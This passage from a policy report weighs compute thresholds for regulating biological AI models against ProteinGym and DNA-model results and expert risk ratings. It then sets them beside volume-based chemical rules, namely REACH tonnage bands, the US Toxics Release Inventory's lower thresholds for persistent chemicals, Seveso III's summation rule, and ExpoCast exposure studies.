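Here n is the number of mutations and d is the difference between a mutation's positions in the two rankings. The score is 1 if the rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows average scores for five sizes of ESM2. The compute figures for the four smaller versions are calculated as if each was trained on the same amount of data as the 150-million-parameter version.

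| ESM2 version | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | ProteinGym score |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | 2 × 10^20 | 0.32 |
| 150 million | 9 × 10^20 | 0.39 |
| 650 million | 4 × 10^21 | 0.41 |
| 3 billion | 2 × 10^22 | 0.41 |
| 15 billion | 4 × 10^22 | 0.40 |

Scores rise with compute only up to the 650-million-parameter version. The largest version used about ten times as much compute and did no better. GEMME, a statistical method that compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives and needs almost no training compute, scores about 0.45, higher than all five versions.

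The likely reason is that ESM2 learns by predicting hidden parts of natural protein sequences. Extra compute makes it better at that, but beyond some point this no longer helps it judge which mutations will damage a protein. The case for compute thresholds depends on more compute reducing a model's error and on lower error making the model more capable, and the second step seems to fail here. This result covers only one family of models and one kind of task. Larger models could still be better at designing new proteins, which ProteinGym does not test.

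Results for DNA models are also mixed. Arc Institute's *Evo* reports on more than 300 DNA models, with between 6 million and 1 billion parameters, trained with increasing amounts of compute. Some designs gained more from additional compute than others. Transformers, the standard design for language models, scaled less well when reading DNA one letter at a time. The same number of operations can therefore produce different levels of capability in two models trained on the same kind of data.

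*What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) compares four DNA models with a simple method that counts how often each six-letter combination appears in a sequence. On classification tasks where guessing scores about 0 and perfect answers score 1, counting averaged 0.500. The best DNA model, NTv3, averaged 0.562, and the other three scored between 0.427 and 0.493. The comparison does not isolate the effect of scale, but it shows that a compute-intensive biological model can be less useful than simple counting.

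Better data can also replace some compute. *ProtModernBERT* attributes the low training compute of small models such as ESM2-150M, compared with ProtBERT, to improvements in data selection and training methods. This evidence is suggestive at best, because lower compute does not prove that a smaller model is as capable, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's view that progress in biology depends heavily on data.

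### Which biological tools worry experts

The most systematic attempt to rate the danger of biological models is the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (Webster and colleagues, 2025), which RAND produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. As Zakaria (2026) explains in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, viral vector design, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They found 1,131 tools and selected 57 for detailed assessment. They judged what each tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it, then combined these judgments into a single score.

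RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were rated "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing case-by-case follow-up). The remaining 29 required no immediate action. The Red tools were 23% of a group selected for being state of the art, so the share among all 1,131 tools would probably be much lower. More than 60% of the Red tools were open source. The score includes availability, so it is closer to a measure of risk than of capability alone, and two equally capable tools could receive different ratings.

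The index cannot show directly how well a threshold of 10^23 would have worked. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the 57 tools, and they interpret this as a precaution against misuse. Without the names, nobody outside the project can look up how much compute the Red tools used.

Most of them were still probably below the threshold. Only a few biological models are known to have exceeded 10^23 FLOP, and many of the index's categories consist of specialized tools, which tend to be small. Zakaria says many biological tools need only modest compute and open datasets. RAND adds that several Red tools could help predict which mutations might allow a pandemic pathogen to evade immunity. This resembles the task in ProteinGym, where scale stopped helping well below 10^23 FLOP. The tasks are not identical, because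 ProteinGym covers many kinds of protein and evading immunity is a different property from working normally. But if the same pattern holds, a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would miss some of the tools that most concern these experts.

Many developers also build on existing models. In Epoch AI's 2026 survey, 253 of the 1,196 models were adapted from an earlier one, and 58 of those started from ESM2. Adapting a model usually takes far less compute than training the original. Unless the law also counts the original training, a developer could build a specialized tool that draws on what ESM2 learned and report only the small amount of compute used to adapt it.

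Chemistry provides an even clearer example of a model that raises concern despite being trained with little compute. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported that a small model meant for drug discovery could also propose highly toxic molecules. Models of this size take so little compute to train that they fall far below every threshold in any current or past AI law. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover ordinary student projects.

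### What the training data contributes

To separate the effect of data from the effect of compute, a researcher would ideally train two models with the same number of operations, one with dangerous material in its data and one without. Evo 2 comes close to being the second model. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes out of its training data, then tested whether it had learned about them anyway. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving these viruses. Testers also tried to make it produce proteins from disease-causing viruses, and the developers described the results as effectively random.

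Judged by training compute alone, Evo 2 would be the most dangerous biological model in the table above, but it was close to useless when tested in the area where a genome model would cause the most concern. Missing training data is a much more likely explanation than too little compute, because Evo 2 performs well on many other kinds of DNA. However, the developers ran these tests themselves, and poor results on some tasks do not rule out every use.

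Removing viral proteins from a model's training data may barely change its training compute. Epoch AI reports that they make up about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a protein database. If a developer removed them all and trained on the rest for the same number of passes, compute would fall by roughly 2%, assuming that viral proteins are about as long as the others. The European Commission accepts errors of up to 30% in compute estimates, so a regulator looking only at the total could not tell whether a model had been trained with or without viral proteins.

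The training data for the downloadable version of ESM3 also excludes certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. Later training can partly undo such exclusion, especially when anyone can download the model's weights. The practice is also rare. In Epoch AI's 2026 survey, only 1.4% of the biological models other than frontier language models had any documented safeguard, and about a third of the biology-specific models with safeguards were trained on filtered data.

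Including or leaving out certain data can therefore make a model more or less dangerous than one would expect from its size. Epoch AI found 38 models trained on GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences used mainly for models about pathogens. Proposals such as Biosecurity Data Levels would grade the data itself, which would distinguish such a model from one trained only on plant enzymes.

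### How strong is the evidence of danger?

All of this assumes that AI models can add meaningfully to biological risk, which some researchers doubt. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2025) reviewed the evidence for two ways this might happen. A language model could help someone find information and plan an attack, or a biological tool could help someone design a new agent. The paper found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative, or had weak or poorly documented methods. It concluded that neither kind of model posed an immediate risk on the available evidence. This supports the broader criticism of compute thresholds made by Hooker, a co-author, because researchers can hardly say how much compute makes a class of models dangerous if they have not shown that it is dangerous.

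Newer results have weakened this case for general-purpose models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tracks more than a dozen measures of biological ability for models from nine companies over more than three years. It finds that frontier models have surpassed human experts on its tests and are still improving. These models also tend to be trained with the most compute, so in the text domain a compute threshold identifies many of the models with the strongest biological knowledge.

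Peppin and colleagues could reply that a high test score does not prove that a model would help someone carry out an attack, because that person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. A RAND researcher quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) says that AI's biological capabilities are advancing very fast but have not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. The sceptics' claim that language models lack relevant ability now looks out of date, but their claim that nobody has measured the resulting risk is harder to dismiss.

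The evidence for specialized biological tools is less settled. A National Academies study commissioned under the 2023 executive order concluded in 2025 that no available AI tool could design a working new virus from scratch, and that the data needed to train one did not exist. Later that year, researchers at Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the genomes produced working viruses in the laboratory. These viruses are comparatively simple and do not infect people, so the study's conclusion may still hold for viruses that do. But the result came sooner than a reader of the study would have expected.

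Language models and biological tools may also be dangerous in different ways. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* explains that language models might help people with little training do what experts can already do, while some biological tools could let experts do something new and more deadly. It warns that policies written for language models, including reporting rules for models trained with very large amounts of compute, may do little about biological tools. A FLOP used to train on text could therefore contribute to a different kind of harm than a FLOP used to train on proteins, which makes the two FLOPs difficult to compare on one scale.

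The division is also becoming less clear. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience says he expects people to ask general-purpose AI agents biological questions, and the agents to run a set of narrow tools and explain the results in ordinary language. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, considers whether such combinations carry risks that neither part has alone. Zakaria makes the same point about the tools in the Global Risk Index.

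A biological tool can become more dangerous without any change in its own training compute, because someone else has built a better language model. Suppose a tool trained with 10^21 FLOP is so hard to operate that only a few specialists can use it. If a general-purpose model trained with 10^26 FLOP learns to run it, many more people can benefit from the tool or misuse it. This is a problem for any threshold that applies to one model at a time.

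### Does danger per FLOP differ?

It probably does. Biological models trained with around 10^23 FLOP are among the largest in their field, and experts have expressed serious concern about tools that are likely smaller. A text model of that size is unremarkable, and the language models that now beat experts on biology tests are mostly much larger. But no study has measured the danger of text and biological models on a common scale, and this comparison relies on expert ratings for biological models and test scores for text models. There is even less evidence for computer code, chemical structures and other domains.

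The evidence is stronger that compute predicts danger less well among biological models than among text models. The ProteinGym results, the scaling experiments on DNA and the tests of Evo 2 all support this, and they come from different kinds of model. They also suggest that differences in danger among biological models with similar compute may be at least as large as the average difference between biology and text. This weakens the case for a lower biological threshold, even if biological models are more dangerous per FLOP on average. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would draw attention to the largest models, including one whose developers removed the most worrying data, and would probably miss many of the small tools that experts rated Red.

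The Global Risk Index team may already have better evidence. For each risk category, it could publish how many of the 57 tools it assessed were above and below 10^23 FLOP, without naming any of them.

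## How do chemical laws set duties by volume, and when do they lower the threshold?

Chemical regulators have tied duties to volume for decades, and they often lower the threshold for substances with particular hazards. Duties under the EU's REACH depend on how many tonnes of a substance a firm makes or imports each year. Those under the US Toxics Release Inventory depend on how many pounds a facility handles in a year, and those under the EU's Seveso III Directive depend on how many tonnes are present on a site. The lowest threshold in the US inventory is more than a hundred million times smaller than the ordinary one, a far larger gap than the thousandfold one in the 2023 executive order on AI.

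### REACH's tonnage bands

REACH is the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). Its article "No data, no market" bars firms from making or selling a substance in the EU until they have completed any required registration. The duty starts at one tonne a year, and each manufacturer or importer counts only its own volume. Two firms that each make 60 tonnes a year are both in the band from 10 to 100 tonnes, even though 120 tonnes reach the market.

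To register, a firm sends the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier describing the substance, its uses, its hazard classification and how to handle it safely. The dossier also contains safety data, and the amount required depends on the firm's tonnage band. Firms registering the same substance normally submit these data together, but each has to provide only the data its own band requires.

| Yearly volume per firm | Annex | Main additions |
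|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne or more | VII | Physical and chemical properties; skin and eye damage; skin allergy; gene mutation in bacteria; acute toxicity by mouth; short-term tests on water fleas and algae; biodegradability |
| 10 tonnes or more | VIII | Genetic damage in mammalian cells; acute toxicity by a second route; a 28-day toxicity study; screening for reproductive effects; a short-term test on fish |
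| 100 tonnes or more | IX | A 90-day toxicity study; effects on unborn young in one species; long-term tests on fish and water fleas |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | X | Effects on unborn young in a second species; a fuller study of reproduction; long-term tests on organisms living in sediment |

The requirements are cumulative, so a firm making 1,000 tonnes must meet all those in the table. Most tests in the lowest band are quick and measure immediate harm, often in cells, bacteria or small water organisms. The upper bands add studies in which animals are observed for months or their offspring are examined.

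The bands use volume as a proxy for exposure, but they also keep costs in proportion to sales. A firm selling 1,000 tonnes can recover the price of a long animal study more easily than one selling two tonnes. High compute thresholds spare small AI developers in much the same way. Few new substances reach the highest band. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025*, a report by the British regulator on the UK's version of REACH, counts 116 registrations of novel substances from 2021 to 2025, with 83 in the lowest band and 6 in the highest.

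The European Union lets firms replace some of the tests in the table with data on similar substances, experiments on cells, or computer models that predict toxicity from a molecule's structure, if they justify the substitution. It allows tests on vertebrates only as a last resort.

### One substance from 5 to 150 tonnes

Suppose a firm invents a solvent and plans to make 5 tonnes a year. It submits the data required by Annex VII with basic information on exposure, and it can start production if ECHA raises no objection within three weeks. During those weeks ECHA checks only that the dossier is complete, not the quality of the data.

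Test results that suggest a chemical is hazardous can add to a firm's duties even if its volume stays the same. Under the text that the European Union consolidated in August 2023, if a 5-tonne solvent gives a worrying result in the bacterial mutation test, the firm must also test it on mammalian cells, which is normally required only at 10 tonnes. The firm must also propose an appropriate animal study, or the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) may require one, although that study normally belongs to the 100-tonne band.

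Sales then rise to 12 tonnes. The firm must tell ECHA immediately what further information it needs, and must update its registration. It must now supply the data in Annex VIII, including the 28-day study and the reproductive screening. It can leave out the 28-day study if it can show that people will have no relevant exposure to the solvent.

At ten tonnes, the firm must also write a chemical safety report. It first assesses the solvent's hazards to human health and the environment, its physical dangers such as flammability, and whether it persists and builds up in living things. The assessment ends there unless the solvent meets at least one of the listed hazard criteria, in which case the firm must also estimate exposure for each identified use and judge whether the resulting risk is under control.

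At 150 tonnes a year, the firm must supply the data in Annex IX, but before running new tests it has to send ECHA a testing proposal and a timetable and wait for a decision. The UK has kept this procedure, which HSE says is meant to meet the law's information needs without unnecessary tests on vertebrates. A firm can therefore be selling 150 tonnes a year before the 90-day study has begun. An AI developer, by contrast, can usually tell before the main training run that a model will cross a compute threshold.

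The method of counting also matters near a threshold. For the new solvent, the total for the calendar year decides the band. For substances already on the market when REACH began, the European Union originally used the average of the three preceding years if the firm had made or imported the substance continuously. A firm that made 40, 80 and then 150 tonnes would have averaged 90, and so stayed below the 100-tonne threshold for another year. Averaging makes a single unusual year less likely to move a firm into a higher band, but it also delays the move when production grows steadily.

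### Exceptions above and below the threshold

REACH sometimes raises the threshold when exposure is likely to be low. One example is a transported isolated intermediate, a substance that one site makes and another site turns into another substance. If both sites keep it under strictly controlled conditions, the registrant normally has to provide only the safety data it already has. It must supply the data in Annex VII only above 1,000 tonnes a year, whereas our solvent's manufacturer had to supply them from one tonne. A firm that cannot confirm the controls must meet the ordinary requirements.

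Polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, need no registration at any volume. ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021) explains that there are very many of them and that their large molecules generally make them a low concern. However, a firm that makes or imports a polymer may have to register the smaller molecules it is built from, if nobody further up the supply chain has done so.

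Firms can also have duties for substances below one tonne. If a firm sells a substance that meets the criteria for being hazardous, either alone or in a hazardous mixture above certain concentrations, ECHA expects the firm to notify it of the substance's classification and labeling within a month. This duty comes from a separate EU law on classification and has no minimum tonnage. It is much lighter than registration because the firm reports what it knows about the hazard and does not have to run the tests in Annex VII.

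### Earlier deadlines for known hazards

When REACH took effect in 2007, tens of thousands of substances were already on the European market. Registering them all at once would have overwhelmed ECHA and industry, so the European Union set three deadlines based on hazard as well as volume.

| Deadline | Substances already on the market | Yearly volume per firm |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2010 | Carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants in the two strongest categories | 1 tonne or more |
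| December 1, 2010 | Substances very toxic to aquatic life, with possible long-term effects | 100 tonnes or more |
| December 1, 2010 | All others | 1,000 tonnes or more |
| June 1, 2013 | All others | 100 tonnes or more |
| June 1, 2018 | All others | 1 tonne or more |

A firm making 2 tonnes of a known carcinogen therefore had to register seven and a half years before a firm making 2 tonnes of an ordinary substance. For the first deadline, the threshold for carcinogens was a thousandth of the general one, the same ratio as between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP in the executive order.

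The two rules applied that ratio differently. REACH's lower threshold covered individual substances that already had a hazard classification, while the executive order's lower threshold covered every biological sequence model, with or without evidence that it was dangerous. The REACH approach produced fewer false alarms but depended on earlier testing. If a substance made at 2 tonnes a year caused cancer but nobody had discovered this, it had no classification, and its maker could wait until 2018 to register it. The earliest deadline therefore worked best for collecting data on hazards that regulators already partly understood.

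The gap was also temporary. By June 2018 the general threshold had come down to one tonne, so hazard had determined only who had to register first. A regulator starting an AI regime could likewise begin with the models that cause most concern, without having to decide permanently how much more dangerous one data domain is than another.

### The Annex III screen

REACH also allowed reduced data for some substances in the lowest band, 1 to 10 tonnes, if they were already on the market when it began. Their manufacturers had to submit the full data in Annex VII only if the substance met the criteria in Annex III. Otherwise, as REACH Online's *Annex VII* shows, they had to submit only physical and chemical properties, such as melting point and flammability, and did not have to test for toxicity. Newly invented substances did not qualify for this reduction.

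REACH Online's *Annex III* sets out two ways for a substance to meet the criteria. The first is a prediction that it probably belongs in the strongest categories for cancer, mutation or reproductive harm, or that it persists and builds up in the environment. The second covers substances with dispersed uses, particularly in consumer products, but only if they are also likely to fall into some health or environmental hazard class.

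The screen relies on prediction because it is used to choose which substances need testing before the tests are done. Besides existing evidence, firms can use (quantitative) structure-activity relationships, or (Q)SARs, models that estimate a molecule's toxicity from its structure. Training data domain would similarly be used to predict which AI models need testing.

In practice the screen was broad and difficult to use. In May 2016, two years before the last registration deadline, ECHA published a list of substances likely to meet the criteria. *ECHA Publishes Annex III Inventory* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2016) reports that the list had 64,899 entries. For comparison, the EU's inventory of substances on the market before 1981 has about 100,000. The two lists may not overlap completely, and many of the listed substances may never have been made in registrable amounts, but the screen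 clearly covered far more than a few exceptional cases.

A firm could still argue that its substance did not meet the criteria. But ECHA acknowledged that showing this took considerable resources and expertise in interpreting (Q)SARs, and that registrants might make mistakes such as relying on an unsuitable model. Many of these firms were small, and they needed to have or hire a specialist to use a concession meant to save them money on tests. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) explained the process to them, with scenarios for both the reduced and the full set of data.

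In May 2023, ECHA removed the list from its website because the deadline had passed and new information or better prediction methods might have appeared since, according to Lisam's *List of Substances Not Benefitting from Reduced Information Requirements Removed* (2023). The reduced requirements remained available.

None of this establishes how accurate the screen was, because the number of entries includes every substance the predictions flagged, whether or not it was hazardous. Missed hazards are especially hard to find, because a firm that wrongly concludes its substance is harmless does not have to run the toxicity tests that would expose the mistake. A domain-specific compute threshold would have the same weakness if models below it never underwent capability evaluations.

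### From pounds to grams in the United States

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, is a public record of how much of certain chemicals US facilities release or manage as waste. A facility in a covered industry must report on a listed chemical if it makes or processes over 25,000 pounds of it in a year. For any other use of the chemical, the yearly threshold is 10,000 pounds. The thresholds apply to the amount a facility handles, so one that releases nothing may still have to report. Crossing a threshold does not limit how much of the chemical the facility may use.

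In January 1999, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed much lower thresholds for a group of chemicals that last a long time and build up in living things, in *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals* (1999). EPA adopted a final rule that October and later extended the approach to lead.

The regulation now calls this group "chemicals of special concern". FindLaw and CustomsMobile reproduce the group's thresholds under the title *Lower thresholds for chemicals of special concern*. The table shows some of these thresholds, along with the ordinary ones and the one for PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, a large family of very durable synthetic chemicals).

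| Chemical | Yearly threshold | Reduction from 25,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listed chemical, manufactured or processed | 25,000 pounds (11.3 tonnes) | None |
| Ordinary listed chemical, other uses | 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) | 2.5 times |
| Lead, aldrin, polycyclic aromatic compounds, listed PFAS | 100 pounds (45 kg) | 250 times |
| Mercury compounds, chlordane, hexachlorobenzene | 10 pounds (4.5 kg) | 2,500 times |
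| Dioxins and similar compounds | 0.1 grams | About 113 million times |

EPA explains that these chemicals are a particular concern because, besides being toxic, they stay in the environment for long periods, resist destruction and accumulate in body tissue. The amount handled in one year is then a poor guide to how much people will eventually encounter. A simple calculation shows the effect. If a facility releases R pounds of a chemical every year and half of what is in the environment breaks down in a time h, measured in years, the amount present eventually levels off at

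S = R × h / ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.69. Suppose one facility releases 25,000 pounds a year of a chemical with a half-life of one week. The amount in the environment levels off at around 690 pounds. Another facility releases only 100 pounds a year, but its chemical has a half-life of ten years, and the amount eventually reaches about 1,440 pounds. The second facility handles far less and leaves twice as much behind. Accumulation in body tissue can widen the difference further, because animals may carry a higher concentration than the water around them.

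The 1999 rule applied this reasoning by setting two thresholds. The 100-pound threshold was for chemicals that have a half-life of at least two months in water, soil or sediment and build up in aquatic organisms to at least 1,000 times the surrounding concentration. The 10-pound threshold was for those with a half-life of at least six months and a concentration factor of at least 5,000. Scientists can measure both properties, so a manufacturer who disagrees with a listing can dispute specific measurements. The executive order gave no comparable reason for setting its biological threshold at 10^23 FLOP.

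Dioxins needed their own threshold because they normally form only as by-products, in tiny quantities, for example when waste burns. No facility would ever produce 25,000 pounds, so none would have had to report dioxins under the ordinary threshold. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP has a similar effect on today's biological sequence models. However, EPA also lowered the dioxin threshold because it had evidence that very small amounts are harmful, and there is much less evidence of that kind about small biological models.

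The reporting threshold for lead depends on its form. Reporting guidance in *B.3.b. Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals and Chemical Categories Overview* puts the threshold at 100 pounds from January 1, 2001, but keeps the ordinary thresholds for lead contained in stainless steel, brass or bronze. A factory that uses 3,000 pounds of lead a year to make batteries must report, while one that processes the same amount in brass need not. To apply this rule, a regulator has to know the lead's form as well as its weight, just as applying a domain-specific compute threshold requires knowing what is in the training data.

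In the defense authorization act for 2020, Congress itself added certain PFAS to the inventory with a threshold of 100 pounds, without waiting for EPA to assess each one's persistence and tendency to accumulate. EPA's *Changes to Reporting Requirements for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2023) then moved them onto the list of chemicals of special concern, which ended an exemption for small concentrations in mixtures but left the threshold unchanged. Of these cases, PFAS come closest to the executive order's treatment of biology, because lawmakers chose a low threshold for a whole family at once.

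### Adding up hazards under Seveso III

REACH and the Toxics Release Inventory generally count each chemical or listed group separately. Planning for explosions or toxic clouds also requires knowing what a site holds in total, so the EU's Seveso III Directive (2012/18/EU) adds together the quantities of different chemicals.

Seveso III sets a lower and an upper threshold for each hazard category, and separate ones for some named substances. Both apply to the largest quantity that is, or is likely to be, on site at any one time. Operators of sites above the lower threshold must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. Those above the upper threshold must also produce a safety report and an internal emergency plan.

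The thresholds vary greatly with hazard. The lower threshold is 5 tonnes for substances in the most acutely toxic category and 5,000 tonnes for flammable liquids stored under ordinary conditions. Methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, has an upper threshold of only 0.15 tonnes.

A site may hold several dangerous substances, each just below its own threshold. To deal with this, the operator divides the quantity of each substance, q, by its threshold, Q, and adds up the results. The directive applies if

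q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Consider a warehouse with three toxic substances, none of which has its own named entry.

| Substance and hazard category | Quantity | Lower threshold | Share of lower threshold | Upper threshold | Share of upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: acute toxicity, category 1 | 2 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 0.40 | 20 tonnes | 0.10 |
| B: acute toxicity, category 2 | 20 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 0.40 | 200 tonnes | 0.10 |
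| C: damage to specific organs after one exposure, category 1 | 15 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 0.30 | 200 tonnes | 0.075 |
| Total | 37 tonnes | | 1.10 | | 0.275 |

No substance reaches half of its own threshold, but the lower-tier sum is 1.10, so the operator has the lower-tier duties. The upper-tier sum is only 0.275, so the heavier duties do not apply. Although A accounts for 2 of the 37 tonnes, it contributes as much to the sum as the 20 tonnes of B. Removing half a tonne of A would bring the lower-tier sum to exactly 1, and the lower-tier duties would still apply.

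The operator calculates separate sums for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards. A site that scores 0.6 for health and 0.6 for physical hazards is therefore outside the directive. A substance that is both toxic and flammable counts toward both sums. The operator may leave out a substance if the site holds no more than 2% of its threshold quantity and it is stored where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

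The rule makes different hazards comparable without measuring the danger of the whole site. It assumes that dangers add up in proportion to quantity, so half the threshold quantity of one poison plus half that of another counts as a full threshold. That is reasonable for two poisons stored side by side, but it can underestimate the danger of two chemicals that react violently with each other. A similar sum could count compute used to train on text and on biological data toward one total, but it would miss any extra danger from combining the abilities learned from each.

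## How well has volume worked as a stand-in for chemical risk?

Production volume alone poorly predicts how much of a chemical reaches people. Predictions improve when researchers also know how people use the chemical. Volume thresholds also leave some known carcinogens and reproductive toxicants without a safety assessment. Many firms whose chemicals exceed REACH's thresholds have supplied too little of the required safety data, but this is a failure of enforcement rather than of volume as a proxy.

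### Comparing volume with chemicals in people's bodies

The most direct test comes from ExpoCast, an EPA project to predict exposure to thousands of chemicals quickly. Its researchers used urine measurements from NHANES, a national health survey run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They estimated people's daily intake of each chemical from its concentration in urine, assuming that people excrete a chemical as fast as they take it in. They then tested how well production volume, type of use and other easily obtained facts predicted the estimated intakes.

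They reported the results as R², the share of the variation in intake that a set of predictors explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the logarithm of a chemical's intake, ŷ is the predicted value and ȳ is the average across all chemicals. R² is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the predictions are no better than predicting the average for every chemical.

*High-Throughput Models for Exposure-Based Chemical Prioritization in the ExpoCast Project* (Wambaugh, Setzer and colleagues, 2013), the project's first study, found that information on use predicted exposure best. *High Throughput Heuristics Can Forecast Human Exposure to Environmental Chemicals* (Wambaugh, 2013) gives detailed results for 82 chemicals. The team used two existing models, RAIDAR and USEtox, which estimate how much of each kilogram released into the environment eventually reaches people. Multiplying that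 estimate by production volume gives the predicted total exposure. The team also recorded whether each chemical had "near-field" uses, meaning indoors or in consumer products.

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Volume × RAIDAR estimate | 0.04 |
| Volume × RAIDAR estimate, plus near-field use | 0.11 |
| Volume × USEtox estimate | 0.06 |
| Volume × USEtox estimate, plus near-field use | 0.13 |
| Near-field use alone | 0.10 |
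| Near-field use plus volume | 0.12 |

Adding use to either volume-based prediction raised R² by 0.07, while adding volume to a use-based prediction raised it by only 0.02. On a standard score that penalizes each extra predictor, use alone did slightly better than use and volume together. The best combination the team tried reached an R² of only 0.19, partly because many of the chemicals were below the detection limit in more than half of the samples. Their true intakes were therefore uncertain, which would lower the R² of any predictor.

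A chemical's use matters because a kilogram of an ingredient in skin lotion goes straight onto people, while a kilogram of an industrial solvent may never leave the factory. Wambaugh notes that most chemicals with typical concentrations above the detection limit were not produced in high volumes. CDC chooses which chemicals to look for, so this does not mean that small-volume chemicals usually reach people.

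### Adding more detail about use

The team's next study covered 106 chemicals and is the subject of Wambaugh (2014), in *Updates on EPA's High-Throughput Exposure Forecast (ExpoCast) Research project*. The researchers searched combinations of use categories, physical properties and production volume for the set that best explained the intakes. As a check, they included two columns of random numbers, and the search correctly left both out. It settled on five predictors:

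- use in both consumer products and industrial processes
- use in industrial processes only
- use as an active ingredient in pesticides
- use as an inactive ingredient in pesticides
- total production volume

Together these five predictors explained about half of the variation, and they worked for every age, sex and body-mass index group the researchers examined. Volume therefore carries some information about exposure. The finer use categories probably account for much of the improvement over the first study, but the second study also had more chemicals and a wider choice of predictors.

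The researchers used the five predictors to estimate exposure to 7,968 chemicals, most of which had no other numerical estimate, according to the American Chemical Society's *Scientists rank thousands of substances according to potential exposure level* (2014). Extrapolating this far is risky because 76 of the 106 chemicals with measured intakes were active ingredients in pesticides, compared with about one in nine of the larger group. More than half of the 7,968 also had no recorded use in any of the four categories.

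Triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient once common in soap and toothpaste, shows how a category can mislead. Earlier studies estimated average intake at 2.5 to 2.9 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. The ExpoCast model's central estimate was 0.0012, about 2,000 times too low, and even the upper end of its range was roughly 30 times too low. Wambaugh explains that the model treated triclosan as a pesticide ingredient, and people take in far less of most pesticide ingredients than of other chemicals. The label was correct, but it didn't account for people using triclosan in toothpaste.

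### Volume by route of exposure

Ring, Arnot and colleagues (2019), in *Consensus Modeling of Median Chemical Intake for the U.S. Population*, addressed this problem by allowing a chemical to reach people by up to four routes at once: consumer products, food, pesticides used at a distance and industrial releases at a distance. They combined 13 predictors, applying each only to the routes where it made sense, and compared the results with intakes for 114 chemicals measured in urine or blood. R² rose to about 0.8.

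That still leaves large errors for individual chemicals, because the intakes varied so widely, with a standard deviation of a factor of 132. With an R² of 0.8, the typical error is about 132 raised to the power √0.2, or roughly ninefold. This is accurate enough to separate chemicals whose exposures differ a thousandfold, but not to determine whether a chemical with exposure close to a threshold is above or below it.

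Exposure through consumer products was associated with intakes about 145 times the overall average, and exposure through food with intakes about 21 times the average. In the combined model, production volume was a significant predictor of intake only for pesticides. On its own, volume also correlated with intake for chemicals in consumer products, but other predictors in the model may already have captured that effect.

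These results may somewhat understate how well volume predicts intake, because Ring and colleagues had poor data on volume. Firms report US production in broad bands, such as 1 million to 10 million pounds a year. Where a firm kept its volume confidential, the researchers substituted an average, and where the volume was too small to be reported, they assumed 12,500 pounds. But when they roughly doubled the assumed volume of all the unreported chemicals, the number of chemicals whose intake might exceed 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, a high level, rose only from 1,880 to 1,962.

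The exposure route is also hard to determine. For most chemicals nobody has recorded it, so Ring and colleagues trained a model to predict it from molecular structure and physical properties. Depending on the route, the model missed 17% to 36% of the chemicals known to reach people that way. An AI regulator that had to infer an AI model's data domain from indirect evidence could make similar errors.

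All three studies describe typical exposure in the general population, so they provide little information about workers, who may handle a chemical that hardly anyone else encounters. They also don't measure toxicity.

### Hazardous substances below ten tonnes

REACH requires a chemical safety assessment only at ten tonnes a year or more, but its drafters doubted that this threshold was right for the most hazardous substances. They told the Commission to consider extending the requirement to smaller volumes of substances known or presumed to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm (CMR substances). The Commission ordered several studies. The first two came before the 2018 registration deadline, so they had to simulate which substances firms would register. One estimated that the lowest tonnage band would contain more than 100 unidentified CMR substances.

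The European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) later provided real data. By the end of 2019, firms had registered 9,264 substances at 1 to 10 tonnes with the full set of data for that band.

| Substances registered at 1 to 10 tonnes | Number | Known CMR substances | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also registered by some firm at higher volumes | 3,520 | 209 | 5.9% |
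| Registered only at 1 to 10 tonnes | 5,744 | 85 | 1.5% |

The ten-tonne threshold missed the 85 CMR substances in the second row. Eleven of them had been through a comparable assessment under an older law, but the other 74 had no such assessment. For those 74, manufacturers had not estimated how much reached workers or consumers in each use. Other EU laws on workplaces, products and waste still applied, but each business using one of the substances had to work out the risks for itself from general safety information.

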